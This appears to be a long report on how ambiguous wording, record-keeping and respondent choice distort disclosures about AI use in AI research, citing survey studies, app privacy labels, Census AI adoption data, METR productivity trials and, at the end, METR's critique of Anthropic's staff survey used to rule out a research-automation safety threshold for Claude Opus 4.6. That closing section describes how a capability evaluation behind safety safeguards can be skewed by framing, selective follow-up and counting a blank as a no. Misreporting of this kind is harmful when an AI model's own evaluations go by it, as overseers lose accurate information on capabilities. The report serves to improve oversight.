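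A study of smoking shows that people can misread a question without finding it difficult. Suessbrick, Schober and Conrad asked 125 people questions by telephone from a long-running US government survey on tobacco. Afterwards, the respondents filled in a multiple-choice questionnaire about how they had interpreted the words. They then answered the survey again with the official definitions beside the questions. The first question was "Have you smoked at least 100 cigarettes in your entire life?" Some people had counted cigars, pipes or marijuana, while others had left out cigarettes they had only puffed on or had not bought themselves. *Promoting Uniform Question Understanding in Today's and Tomorrow's Surveys* (Conrad and Schober, 2005) reports that these different readings put 10% of respondents in the wrong group, smokers or nonsmokers, for the rest of the survey. *When Do Misunderstandings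 Matter?*, which covers 131 interviews about tobacco use, gives the figure as 12%.

Yet when DeMaio (1992) tested the question in 21 interviews, no respondent had difficulty answering it. People who are sure they know what a cigarette is don't hesitate or complain. Finding such errors requires cognitive interviews, in which respondents explain how they understood an item and the interviewer probes even words that seem obvious.

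Most misreadings in the smoking study did not make answers unreliable. Respondents' definitions differed from the survey's on at least one feature 59% of the time, but only 45% of those cases, or about 27% of the total, produced unreliable answers. Someone who wrongly counts cigars as cigarettes still answers correctly if they have never smoked anything. People writing disclosure items can therefore ignore many ambiguities and concentrate on those that affect how companies would report their actual practices.

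### Forms with their own vocabulary

Officials often have to give an ordinary word an unusual meaning, because a rule must separate what counts from what doesn't. In the main US employment survey, a person who babysits for several families has one job. In one interview, a respondent who was still on the payroll while school was out hesitated when asked about doing "work for pay" that week. The interviewer replied, "it's your call," and treated the answer as a yes, though under the official definition it should have been a no.

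Company staff have the same trouble with forms about their own products, and the closest parallel to AI disclosure is in app stores. Since December 2020, Apple has required developers who submit a new or updated app to fill in a form about the data it handles. Apple turns the answers into a privacy label, a short public summary on the app's page. Google introduced its own version in 2022. On both forms, developers have to describe the products they know best in terms chosen by the store.

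According to *The Design of the User Interfaces for Privacy Enhancements for Android* (2021), Apple defines "collect" as transmitting data off the device, which is narrower than the ordinary meaning. By that definition, an app that reads a user's contacts but keeps them on the phone does not collect them. Google distinguishes collecting, in which the developer retrieves data through the app, from sharing, in which data goes from the device to a third party. If an app contains an advertising company's code that sends data straight to that company, the app shares data without collecting any.

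Li, Reiman and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Challenges for Developers to Create Accurate Privacy Nutrition Labels*, watched 12 developers fill in a replica of Apple's privacy label form for apps they had built, then interviewed them about mismatches between the label and the app. The form displayed key definitions next to the questions, but many developers still assumed more general meanings and made errors as a result. Most thought the labels worthwhile and were willing to disclose. One of the researchers later wrote in *Communications of the ACM* that "even those who attempt accurate representations have trouble doing so".

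A study of twelve people can show how errors arise but not how common they are. In *Unpacking Privacy Labels* (2023), Khandelwal, Nayak and colleagues inspected the code of the 15,000 most popular apps whose developers reported on Google's labels that they shared no data. They found at least one outside library for advertising or analytics in 42% of the apps. Such a library doesn't prove that an app shares data, but its purpose is commonly to send data to someone else. *Do Android App Developers Accurately Report Collection of Privacy-Related Data?* (2024) manually checked 70 apps and found that 37% of the labels denied any sharing with third parties although the apps' privacy policies indicated otherwise. *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) found that most apps with an Apple label reporting no data collection had privacy policies that contradicted the label.

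Some of these developers may have been hiding something, and others didn't know what the outside libraries did. But developers also made errors against their own interest. Khandelwal and colleagues found that 11.5% of apps reported collecting or sharing precise location data even though they lacked the permission needed to read the phone's location. Errors in both directions suggest that confusion played a large part, though the data don't distinguish it from carelessness.

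Labels are even harder to compare between the two stores. *Disclosure Divergence* (2026), a review of this research, cites a study in which Apple's and Google's labels frequently disagreed. The two forms define their terms differently, so in some of those cases both labels could be right. A frontier developer that reports to regulators in two countries could likewise give them accurate answers that disagree.

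The public can then misread the finished label too. In the interviews for *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* (2023), only one iPhone user could correctly define "Data Used to Track You". Another thought "data not linked to you" meant the company didn't collect the data.

Misreadings may not cancel out over many respondents. In *Because I didn't touch these and even don't know why I should*, Alsahdi, Yan and colleagues (2026) followed 926,240 apps and found that fewer than 6% had changed their labels in about four years. From 128 email replies and 19 interviews with developers, they concluded that "ambiguity encourages minimal or optimistic disclosure". This conclusion is tentative because the sample is small and they wrote to 7,000 developers to get it. Still, a developer who sees two defensible readings may plausibly choose the more convenient one without feeling dishonest.

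AI companies would not solve this problem just by giving the form to specialists. Li and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which privacy experts sorted realistic examples of data sharing into set categories. The experts interpreted the categories in very different ways.

### What the Census Bureau's new wording did

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey shows how much a few words can change a measure of AI use. The bureau surveys firms every two weeks, and from September 2023 it asked whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services" during the previous two weeks.

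In November 2025, the Census Bureau replaced "producing goods or services" with "any of its business functions". The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that the measured rate of AI use immediately jumped from about 10% of firms to 17%. The Economic Innovation Group puts the first rate under the new wording at 17.3%. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the rate stayed between 17% and 20% over the following six months, a smaller change than the one that came with the new wording.

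The old question was sound, but readers took the answers to describe AI use in general. The bureau had wanted to exclude minor uses, such as drafting emails, and a firm that used AI only in its marketing could correctly answer no. Surveys of workers found that 35% to 40% used AI on the job, while the firm survey at the time showed 5% to 7% of businesses using it. Several early papers interpreted the low figure as evidence that AI was spreading slowly through American firms. The St. Louis Fed economists conclude that the gap between the surveys was mostly illusory.

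The rewording also changed comparisons between industries. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, gives the increase in reported use for five industries. Reported use rose by 7.5 percentage points, or 159%, in manufacturing and by 10.6 points, or 47%, in professional services. Those figures imply the following rates before and after the rewording.

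| Industry | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Professional services | About 23% | About 33% |
| Manufacturing | About 5% | About 12% |
| Ratio between them | 4.8 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |

No single correction factor could convert one series into the other for every industry, and the same would be true for AI companies. If a regulator changed "used in training models" to "used in research", answers would change little at a company whose AI mostly writes training code, but a lot at one whose AI mostly reads papers and analyses results. Asking the same respondents both questions for a few rounds would measure the effect at each company.

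Respondents may misread even the new wording. Among European firms, the share using AI for any purpose is about five times the share using it in production. The St. Louis Fed economists applied that ratio to the American rate of 7% in early 2025 and predicted that about 34% of American firms used AI for some purpose, double the rate reported under the new question. One likely reason for the gap is that the European survey names eight specific technologies, from speech recognition to text generation, while the American one asks a single general question. Allen suggests another reason, that firms have become used to thinking the survey is about significant uses, in which case they are still answering something like the old question.

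### Five terms in AI research

Questions about AI R&D rely on terms with less settled meanings than "furniture". For each term in the table, two honest laboratories with identical practices could give opposite answers.

| Term | Borderline case | Why one laboratory says yes | Why another says no |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | An AI translates 50,000 lines of human-written code into a faster programming language | The AI wrote every line | People devised everything the code does |
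| Autonomous | An agent runs experiments all night while a researcher who could stop it never does | Nobody intervened | A person set the plan and kept control |
| Substantial | An AI proposes a one-line fix that rescues a failing training run | The run would have failed without it | People did 99% of the work |
| Human review | An AI checks 1,000 code changes and flags 50; an engineer reads those and approves the rest on the AI's report | A person approved every change | Nobody read 950 of them |
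| Used in | A company trains a new model on data that an older model filtered two years ago | The new model depends on the AI's work | No AI took part in this project |

If a form asks what share of code changes receives human review, the two laboratories in the fourth row would report 100% and 5%. A regulator comparing these answers would think that one laboratory had complete oversight and the other had almost none.

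A definition can settle whether translated code counts as AI-generated, but "substantial", unlike the other terms, also needs a quantity and a cut-off. Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is ambiguous because it requires the acceleration to be "substantially attributable" to automation. If a company's progress doubled and AI accounted for 40% of the increase, extra staff for 35% and extra computing power for 25%, AI would be the largest single cause but would explain less than half. Two careful readers could agree on all three percentages and still disagree about whether AI's share was substantial.

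"Used in" is the phrase most like the Census Bureau's. A narrow reading covers only AI that directly shapes the new model, while a wide one also includes AI that wrote the dashboard, searched the literature or tidied the final report. At a company where nearly everyone uses AI daily, the answer under the wide reading is yes for every project. The answers then no longer show differences between companies or years.

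Combining the terms multiplies the possible readings. A question about whether AI "autonomously performs a substantial part of research without human review" contains three terms with at least two readings each, so it could be read as at least eight different questions. If one company answered yes and another answered no, a regulator could learn almost nothing from the difference.

### Splitting the question

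The most effective remedy for a term like "human review" is usually to stop asking about it. The author can instead ask about the separate facts that people have in mind when they use the term. For changes that an AI wrote and the company merged during the reference period, a form could ask:

- How many did a person approve after opening the changed lines?
- How many did a person approve without opening them?
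- How many did the company merge without any person's approval?

If the AI wrote all 1,000 changes in the earlier case, both laboratories would now answer 50, 950 and 0. They needn't agree on what "review" means, and a regulator can apply either definition to the results. The three numbers must also add up to the total, so a simple error is easy to spot.

The split loses some meaning, because a person can open a file without reading it, so the first item is a cruder measure than careful review. It also requires the company's software to log who opened each file. But if two companies count opened files in the same way, those counts are better for comparison than subtle judgements the companies make differently. The judgement can go in a separate item, where readers will recognise it as a judgement.

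Splitting an item also lengthens the form and can raise the total. In November 2025, the Census Bureau began collecting a supplement to its survey that asks about AI use in 15 business functions, such as finance, marketing and research and development. The St. Louis Fed reports that the bureau's more detailed supplements produce higher rates of AI use than the single question. A list probably reminds people of uses they would have forgotten or thought too minor to mention. This makes the answers more accurate, but a regulator who splits an item should not interpret the higher total as growth in AI use.

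Some terms, such as "substantial", don't split well and may need a number instead. The form could ask what share of a project's staff hours went into directing AI, or how much longer the project would have taken without AI, instead of whether AI made a substantial contribution. These questions measure different quantities, and the author should choose between them, because leaving "substantial" in the question makes each respondent choose.

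### Examples of what counts

Examples are easier to add than new items, but they have to clarify the word that respondents misread. The Census Bureau's original question ended with examples: machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition. These helped firms decide what counted as AI, but not whether marketing was part of "producing goods or services", which made more difference to the result.

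A single exclusion can settle a very common borderline case. The New York Fed (2026) did not count firms as AI users in its regional surveys if they used AI only to find information. An item about AI-generated code might include code that AI translated from another language and exclude suggestions that complete less than a line. The opposite choice could also be reasonable, and answers would be just as comparable as long as every company followed the same rule.

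Examples clarify only the cases they name, and respondents may treat the list as complete. Examples also go out of date. A form from 2023 might have excluded autocomplete but not covered agents that work for a whole day, because few people used them then. The form's author should expect to revise the examples every year without changing the definition, and should publish the date of each revision so readers can tell when a change in the answers might come from a change in the list.

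### The trouble with long definitions

A full definition inside the item covers more cases than a few examples can, but respondents may not read it. Official definitions are long, averaging 31 words for purchases, 47 for employment and 103 for housing in the surveys that Conrad and Schober used. The developers in Li and colleagues' study had Apple's definitions in front of them and still relied on their own.

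Experiments with on-screen definitions largely support the objection. In one, Conrad and Schober let respondents click on a term to see what it meant. Respondents looked up definitions in 23% of the awkward cases when told only that definitions were available, and in 83% when told to look them up to be sure they understood correctly. The definitions were the same length in both groups, so length alone can't explain why people skip them. Many respondents don't suspect that a familiar word has a special meaning.

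A second experiment raised that suspicion through the question itself. The researchers asked how many people lived in a house and added one fragment of the official definition. Some respondents saw a fragment about family members away at college, which applied to their case, while others saw one about live-in servants, which didn't. Only the fragment about servants made people more likely to look up the full definition (43% of the time, compared with 25% with no fragment). Reading about servants apparently made people wonder what else the word might cover.

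People also take more care when a mistake would have consequences for them. In another test, participants either reported the number of bedrooms in a home or used that number to look up its rent. Those looking up the rent checked the definition about twice as often (48% of the time, compared with 23%). A company officer who faces penalties for a false statement has more at stake than a laboratory volunteer. But app developers also had something at stake, and the officer may give the form to an engineer who doesn't face those penalties.

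The objection is therefore right about definitions behind a link or in an appendix, but much weaker against short rules in the question itself. An item on AI-generated code could begin, "Count code that AI translated from human-written code as AI-generated." That sentence settles one common case and shows the respondent that the term is technical. The full definition can follow for less common cases, and the instructions should say that answers may be wrong if respondents don't read it. Splitting helps here too, because "opened the changed lines" needs far less explanation than "reviewed".

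### A help line with published rulings

No definition anticipates every case, so companies need somewhere to ask about unclear ones. Studies of conversational interviewing are the best available evidence on how well this might work. The laboratory experiments compared several versions of it, which differed in who could start an explanation and whether the interviewer had to use the official wording.

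| Help available | Correct answers in awkward cases |
|---|---|
| None | 28% |
| Only on request, official wording | 59% |
| Only on request, interviewer's own words | 55% |
| On request or offered, official wording | 66% |
| On request or offered, interviewer's own words | 87% |

A help line that waits for calls resembles the second and third rows. It would be much better than nothing but would miss many errors, because people who have misread a question don't know that they need help. In the national telephone study, respondents asked for only 4% of the explanations they received, and interviewers volunteered the rest. A regulator should therefore contact each company without waiting to be asked. Its staff could read the company's draft answers, ask how the company had treated the likely borderline cases, and explain the rule where the company had not followed it.

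In household surveys, the usual argument against this is the time it takes. Conversational interviews took 80% longer than standardised ones in the national study and more than three times as long in the laboratory, where awkward cases were more common. Each extra minute raised accuracy by about seven percentage points. The extra time adds up in a large survey. The Census Bureau's business survey was receiving about 20,000 responses per round in late 2025, so spending three more minutes on each would add 1,000 hours per round. The method would be much more practical for an AI regulator because it would have few respondents. If ten frontier developers filled in a form, a two-hour call with each would take 20 hours in total.

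Private advice could make companies' answers less comparable, however, since two officials might tell two companies different things. Explanations can also go wrong. *When Do Misunderstandings Matter?* reports that some attempts to clarify a term failed and some seemed to make understanding worse. If officials published each ruling, with the question, the answer and the date it takes effect, other companies could follow it and critics could point out mistakes. For example, officials might rule that approving a week's computing budget doesn't count as approving each training run. The two companies with the Monday budget would then have to give the same answer.

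If rulings are published, a company may not ask for one when the question would reveal how it trains its models, or when it suspects that the ruling will go against it. The regulator can remove names and describe the case in general terms, but there are so few companies that rivals may still guess which one asked. A company with a filing deadline may also have to answer before the ruling arrives.

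The smoking study used a multiple-choice questionnaire to find out what respondents had counted as "smoking". A disclosure form could easily do something similar, without relying on anyone to ask for help. It could describe three or four fictional borderline cases and ask each company whether it had counted such things in its answer. Using fictional cases protects trade secrets, since no company has to describe its own practice. If one company counts translated code as AI-generated and another doesn't, readers will at least know that their percentages aren't comparable, and the regulator will know that it needs to rule on translated code.

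## Who answers, and from records or memory

A developer that understands every word of a disclosure form still has to find the answer. Suppose a regulator asks what share of research staff's working hours went into directing AI agents last quarter. A lawyer receives the form and e-mails the question, without its definitions, to the head of research operations. Nobody records such hours, so the head asks five team leads for a rough figure. Four reply, but two of them consider only the past week. A manager then notices that the average is well below a figure the chief executive gave in an interview, and asks the team leads to look again. They raise their guesses, and the company sends the regulator a new average that has little to do with last quarter's hours, even though nobody has lied.

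### From the request to the reply

Statistical agencies rely on companies for figures on sales, wages and research, so they have studied how companies produce their answers. In 1998 and 1999, the survey researcher Seymour Sudman and colleagues at the US Census Bureau visited 30 large American companies and interviewed the staff who filled in government forms. *A Hybrid Response Process Model for Business Surveys* (Willimack and Nichols, 2010) sets out the model that came from those visits. It keeps Tourangeau's four steps of understanding, retrieving, judging and reporting, and adds four that depend on the organisation. Before anyone reads the question, the company has created some records and not others, chosen a respondent and decided how much priority the request deserves. At the end, someone with authority releases the answer.

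Companies keep records to manage the business, satisfy regulators and follow accounting standards, so they often lack the records needed to fill in a survey form. Many respondents could not say which county a site was in. Communications and transport companies did not divide their revenue among individual sites, because their managers would have had no use for the figures. An AI company probably knows what each team spends on computing power, but it has little reason to record whether a person or an AI thought of an experiment.

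Companies usually gave survey requests to their accountants, who were well trained and conscientious but often new to the job. Willimack and Nichols rarely found the same person handling two consecutive economic censuses, five years apart. The accountants dealt first with requests from management and investors. Requests from statistical agencies came fifth out of six, ahead only of those from outside government, and some companies refused voluntary surveys. A voluntary questionnaire about AI would probably get less care than a securities filing, even from the same staff.

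Respondents also had to decide which part of the company the question covered, and nearly all relied on the mailing label. When two companies had merged and the label named only one, they reported figures only for that one. If a form is addressed to a frontier developer's main American company, the respondent could likewise leave out a research subsidiary abroad.

The question may also change as it passes between colleagues. Bavdaž, in *Sources of Measurement Errors in Business Surveys* (2010), followed a quarterly trade survey through 28 Slovenian businesses. At one large business, a head in the sales department copied the form for the accounting department, where two colleagues shared it, and telephoned a third for the employment figures. Some staff elsewhere passed on the whole questionnaire with its instructions, while others e-mailed excerpts or gave only their own interpretation of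 a question. Bavdaž distinguishes a respondent, who has seen the question, from a data provider, who supplies a number without seeing it. A definition can't help a data provider who never receives it, which is another reason to put the main rules in the item itself, where they are more likely to be copied along with the question.

When their records didn't fit the survey's questions, companies estimated. Some divided revenue among sites in proportion to payroll. An economist who later compared revenue with payroll would find a strong relationship, but only because the company had used one to calculate the other. A developer could create the same problem by estimating each team's time savings from its share of AI-written code. Some of the businesses Bavdaž studied worked out a percentage breakdown once and reused it in later quarters, with the survey staff's agreement. That may be harmless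 for a wholesaler with steady customers, but reusing a year-old estimate of AI use would hide any change since then, which is what a regulator most wants to see.

Before releasing the figures, senior staff at the American companies reconciled them with annual reports and securities filings. This catches slips, but it also makes agreement between a form and a filing weak evidence that either is right. A legal requirement to respond doesn't guarantee accurate answers. More than 90% of businesses eventually answered the mandatory Slovenian survey, but a third of the questionnaires needed some correction or follow-up, and some reluctant respondents gave very rough estimates after repeated reminders.

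### Lessons from business R&D surveys

Official surveys of business R&D are the nearest precedent for asking companies about AI research, and the United States has run one since 1953. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* gives the international definition of R&D as "creative and systematic work undertaken in order to increase the stock of knowledge" and to devise new applications of existing knowledge. An activity must be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. Much of the code in a company-wide figure for AI-written code would not meet these criteria. For instance, if an AI updates the billing system by a well-known method, the work is neither novel nor uncertain.

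American companies use a different definition of R&D in their accounts, taken from accounting standards. The Frascati Manual focuses mainly on who performs the research, while company accounts show who bears the expense. The National Research Council's *Measuring Research and Development Expenditures in the U.S. Economy* (2005) describes an attempt to learn why companies' R&D figures in securities filings differed from their survey answers. The researchers interviewed a few firms about the definitions, but confidentiality rules kept them from producing detailed tables of the discrepancies. A regulator that promises AI companies confidentiality may find it just as hard to explain publicly why their figures disagree.

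*The Business R&D and Innovation Survey* (Hough, Shackelford and colleagues, 2012) describes the redesign that followed from the council's report. The new form went to about 40,000 companies in January 2009, and its first question was whether the company had any R&D. Of the companies that had replied and were classified as providers of R&D services, more than 60% reported no R&D costs. Many did research under contract for clients and did not consider it their own R&D. Another respondent reasoned that the company had no R&D because it had no "scientists in white lab coats".

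Companies that did report R&D often copied the total from their accounts and ignored the form's instructions about what to include and exclude. Some said they already knew what R&D expense was. Others saw that certain instructions, such as one on clinical trials, did not apply to them and assumed that none did. Five rounds of interviews before the launch had not fully exposed these errors. Officials saw them clearly only when they reviewed the answers and asked companies to explain them.

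For the next year's form, the agencies removed the opening yes-or-no question, so every company had to read the questions about costs. They accepted that more companies might wrongly report R&D, because officials could detect that more easily than unreported R&D. They also turned the instructions into questions. A later draft, *Business R&D and Innovation Survey*, asks for the company's total R&D expense and then whether it includes particular costs, such as product support by R&D employees. The company starts with a number it already has and explains how that number differs from the one the agency wants.

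AI disclosure could work the same way. Most developers that publish the share of their code written by AI probably get that figure from an internal dashboard. A form could ask for the dashboard figure and then, item by item, whether it includes experimental scripts, contractors' code and code from subsidiaries. This would be more reliable than giving the company a new definition and trusting it to recalculate.

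The agencies also divided the form by subject, so that finance, personnel and research staff could each answer what they knew. The Census Bureau's *BRD-1 Business R&D Survey* still has seven such sections and warns respondents that they may need help from other departments. But Hough and colleagues found that some intellectual property questions concerned information that companies did not share even with their own finance staff. Similarly, the person compiling the form at a frontier developer may not know that an unreleased model exists.

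To help with coordination, the Census Bureau gave each of the largest R&D companies an account manager, who tried to telephone at least four times. Hough and colleagues report that 93% of these companies responded, compared with 77% overall. The companies were unusually large, so the calls may not explain the whole difference, and a higher response rate doesn't show that the answers were more accurate. But officials learned from the calls how companies compiled their figures, which an AI regulator would also need to know.

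In 2018, the bureau considered asking companies how much of their R&D concerned AI. Riemer (2018), in *Protocol for BRDS Draft Questions*, told interviewers to find out whether financial records identified such work. Interviewers were also to ask whether respondents would count research that only applied AI to a problem, and whether a company with nothing to report would enter a zero or leave the answer blank. The last question matters because whoever compiles the answers may mistake a blank for a no.

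### Developers who thought they were faster

Where no record exists, a company has to rely on what its staff believe. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports the best-known test of such beliefs, a METR trial in which 16 developers completed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for years. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had reduced it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when METR allowed AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

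The developers believed AI had made them 1.25× as fast (1 / 0.80), but the measured figure was 0.84× (1 / 1.19), so they were wrong about the direction of the effect as well as its size. METR knows of no other study that has collected self-reports and field measurements of the same quantity from the same people. But the trial was small and covered experts working in familiar code with the tools of early 2025. Its 19% slowdown doesn't describe current models, and we can't correct a 2026 estimate by dividing it by the developers' error.

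METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) reports data on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out zero effect, and METR considers both unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved.

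The method had become harder to use because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants told METR they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose a developer has two such tasks and eight that take five hours either way. The full list takes 80 hours without AI and 44 with it, a saving of 45%. If the developer holds back the two tasks, the trial measures no saving.

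METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to give up AI. One participant finished none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several agents at once and worked on something else while waiting, so they struggled to say how long any one task had taken. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR still concluded from the new data and its conversations with participants that recent models materially speed up developers.

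A frontier developer checking its staff's estimates would face the same obstacles. It could bar some people from using AI for any of their work, which would stop them from choosing which tasks to submit, but even fewer would volunteer and the company would need more participants for an equally precise result. Fixed tasks, as in METR's later pilot with Claude Fable 5, avoid much of the problem but are less realistic. They could show whether staff tend to overestimate, though probably not by how much in their ordinary work.

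### What records capture and miss

Records avoid the errors of memory, but each kind covers only part of the work.

| Source | Captures | Misses | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version-control tags that mark code as AI-written | Code that reaches the company's repositories | Ideas, abandoned attempts and often later human edits | Low for totals, higher if managers can see each engineer's share |
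| Logs of AI agents | Instructions, actions, approvals and running time | Use of outside tools, and what people did with the output | High, because staff may write candidly or about personal matters |
| Compute accounting | Computing power by job, team or purpose | Whether the work was useful | Low for staff, but commercially sensitive |
| Time-tracking software | Hours spent on each activity | Thinking away from the screen, and mental effort | Very high if it monitors screens |
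| Staff recall | Any kind of work, including conversations | Whatever people forget or misjudge | Low if answers are anonymous |

When an engineer edits AI-written code, the number of lines credited to the AI depends on how the system keeps its records. If an AI writes a 200-line function and an engineer rewrites 120 of the lines, a system that tags whole changes will credit the AI with 200 lines. One that tags individual lines will credit it with 80, and one that records only who submitted the change may credit it with none. Chan and colleagues point to a labelling standard proposed by the coding-tool company Cursor, which could help if several developers adopted it.

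Some of AI's most valuable contributions may leave almost no trace. If a team abandons a line of experiments on an AI's advice, it writes less code and uses less computing. The conversation may be in a log, but nothing connects it to the decision. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers and found that high-level planning took relatively little time but was crucial to a project's productivity. A measure based on hours would therefore give planning too little weight. Chan and colleagues suggest adding questions to the approval process for major decisions, such as starting a training run. People would describe AI's part while they still remembered the decision well, and the company would have a dated record.

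The gaps are often widest for contractors, who may use AI through their own accounts; affiliates, which may keep code in separate repositories; and teams testing unreleased models, which may work in systems that few colleagues can enter. The teams testing unreleased models may well make the most advanced use of AI. If a company's figure leaves out such teams, the company can state their share of its research staff without revealing what they do.

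Researchers can also use AI to estimate uplift from records. Epoch AI asked three AI models how long an experienced engineer would need, without AI, to reproduce each change merged into the public code repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On a small but growing share of the days they contributed, individual engineers produced work that the models estimated would have taken more than 24 hours by hand. The method doesn't rely on anyone's memory, and an evaluator could apply it to private repositories. It still depends on the models' judgement of human working time. It also measures the speed of producing code, and the engineer might never have thought some of that code worth writing by hand.

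Companies can't record what they would have achieved without AI, so estimating uplift still requires judgement. Records are much better for counts and events, such as how many training runs an agent started. Companies can also limit how much collecting records intrudes on researchers' privacy. Chan and colleagues propose software that would use AI to sort the activity on researchers' screens into categories. A company could run it with volunteers for two weeks a quarter, keep only team totals and delete the rest. Volunteers may not be typical, but for most purposes some loss of accuracy seems preferable to watching every researcher all year.

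### Whom to ask about uplift

METR advises AI companies to survey managers or productivity researchers rather than individual staff. Managers and researchers are closer to the decisions about whether AI tools are worth their cost, and METR thinks their answers might be better grounded and less biased. Managers can also compare several people's output. But they may not know how long the work took or how much of it AI did, and METR offers no evidence yet that they estimate more accurately.

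In Redwood Research's critique of the 4× figure, Greenblatt would rather have the views of employees who know exactly how the notions of uplift differ and are interested in AI forecasting than those of an unbiased sample. Greenblatt also thinks well-informed Anthropic employees would put serial labour acceleration closer to 1.5× than 4×. If so, much of the headline figure could depend on whom the company asks. But whoever selects the experts can influence the answer, especially if they judge expertise partly by whether someone's estimate sounds sensible. People interested in forecasting may also share assumptions that their colleagues don't.

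METR and Greenblatt disagree partly because they want to measure different things. METR's advice concerns the value that employees produce, which managers assess as part of their job. Estimating serial labour acceleration requires people to imagine the whole company working faster without AI, which most staff have never had a reason to do. Greenblatt's case is stronger for company-wide acceleration, because surveying more people doesn't correct a misunderstanding that most of them share.

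A company could reduce the risk of hand-picking respondents by offering all its research staff a short test on the definitions and surveying those who pass. It should publish the number invited, the number who passed and the spread of their estimates. It could also put the same question to a random sample of other staff and report the two results separately, since a large gap would show readers that the answer depends on who gives it. Individual staff are the best source on their own recent tasks, and the people who maintain the logs should supply the counts. Greenblatt would ideally have a third party run the surveys the same way at every company, which would also prevent each developer from choosing the group whose opinion suits it best.

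### Dates, totals and the basis of an estimate

Willimack and Nichols found that when a survey's dates didn't match companies' records, the companies tended to choose dates that did. In AI research, a few months can change the answer a lot. If AI's share of an activity rises steadily from 60% in January to 90% in June at two companies, one could report 90% for June and the other 75% for the half-year. A form should therefore set the same calendar dates for everyone, such as 1 April to 30 June. Questions that rely on memory should cover a shorter period, perhaps the last full working week, and staff should answer them within days.

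Records can change after the period ends, so the company should also give the date it extracted them. Bavdaž found that a ledger could show zero sales for a month until someone made the first entries. Similarly, a count of merged code can fall if engineers later remove a faulty change.

The share also depends on whose hours the denominator includes. Suppose employees work 40,000 hours in a week and spend 20,000 of them directing AI, while contractors work 20,000 hours and spend 2,000 directing it. The share is 50% for employees but 37% for the two groups combined. Companies should report the numerator and denominator as well as the percentage, and name the legal entities and types of worker that the total covers. If commercial secrecy rules out publishing the counts, companies should still give them to a regulator or evaluator.

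Finally, each answer should state its basis. In a protocol for testing the US R&D survey, *2009 BRDIS Pre-Testing*, interviewers asked whether respondents would use figures from their books, manipulate those figures or estimate. A disclosure form could require the company to choose one of the same categories for every number:

- For a figure taken directly from records, the company names the system and any teams it leaves out.
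- For a figure calculated from records, it also gives the formula and assumptions.
- For an estimate from judgement, it says how many people contributed, what jobs they do, how the company chose them and how widely their answers ranged.

A company that reuses an old estimate should say when it made the estimate. "Not recorded" should be a separate answer from zero, or companies without records will look the same as companies that didn't use AI. These statements can be short. In the note on Anthropic's code output, Kwa says in one sentence that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

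## Answer options, framing and testing by interview

Well-chosen respondents can still give poor answers, because a form's answer options and the wording around them affect what people report. A staff survey that Anthropic ran before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 is an unusually well-documented example. The company published the results, and METR later saw the questions and criticised them in detail.

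### Sixteen answers about one model

Under the safety framework then in force, once a model could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher" at Anthropic, the company had to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Its automated tests could no longer rule out that Opus 4.6 had this ability, because the model had reached the top of most of them. In the model's system card, Anthropic wrote that its decision rested primarily on a survey of 16 technical staff.

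Anthropic titled the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey". ASL-4 (AI Safety Level 4) was its name for a stricter set of safeguards. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the survey opened by stating in bold that it was "one of our main inputs on ruling out or in ASL-4". Anthropic put the most important question in a table, under a label about the capabilities of an entry-level researcher "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Staff had to judge whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that connects a model to tools and guides it through long tasks). The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

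Eleven people chose that answer. Three thought replacement was likely with the improvements, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted only those five. Several of them had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. The company reported that all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, and it gave the final result as 0 of 16.

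One of the five had never said that the model fell short of the threshold. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, and told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". In its February risk report, Anthropic wrote that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined". METR proposed saying, more accurately, that one participant did not directly answer the question and the other fifteen put the chance below 50% after the follow-up.

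Anthropic also hadn't decided in advance how many positive answers would matter. It broadly expected that a model past the threshold would receive many, from most or all parts of the company. Five out of 16 is 31%, and readers can't tell whether Anthropic would have counted that as "many". Writing down a cut-off before the survey would have made it harder to adjust the interpretation to the result.

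### METR's objections by severity

METR graded its objections by how much they affected the risk report's conclusion that catastrophe from AI automating research was very unlikely. A minor issue was very unlikely to change the conclusion. A significant one created meaningful uncertainty about a claim without overturning the conclusion, and a critical one would probably have overturned it.

| Severity | Objection |
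|---|---|
| Significant | The lowest option covered every probability from 0% to 50% |
| Significant | Staff may not be able to judge AI's effect on their own work accurately |
| Significant | AI could greatly accelerate research without fully automating it |
| Significant | The report gave no argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields |
| Significant, in the original review | Anthropic counted a missing answer as a no |
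| Minor | The title, opening statement and table label may have encouraged reassuring answers |
| Minor | Anthropic followed up only the alarming answers |
| Minor | Only 16 people took part |
| Minor, in the original review | The risk report left out the word "modest" when describing the improvements |

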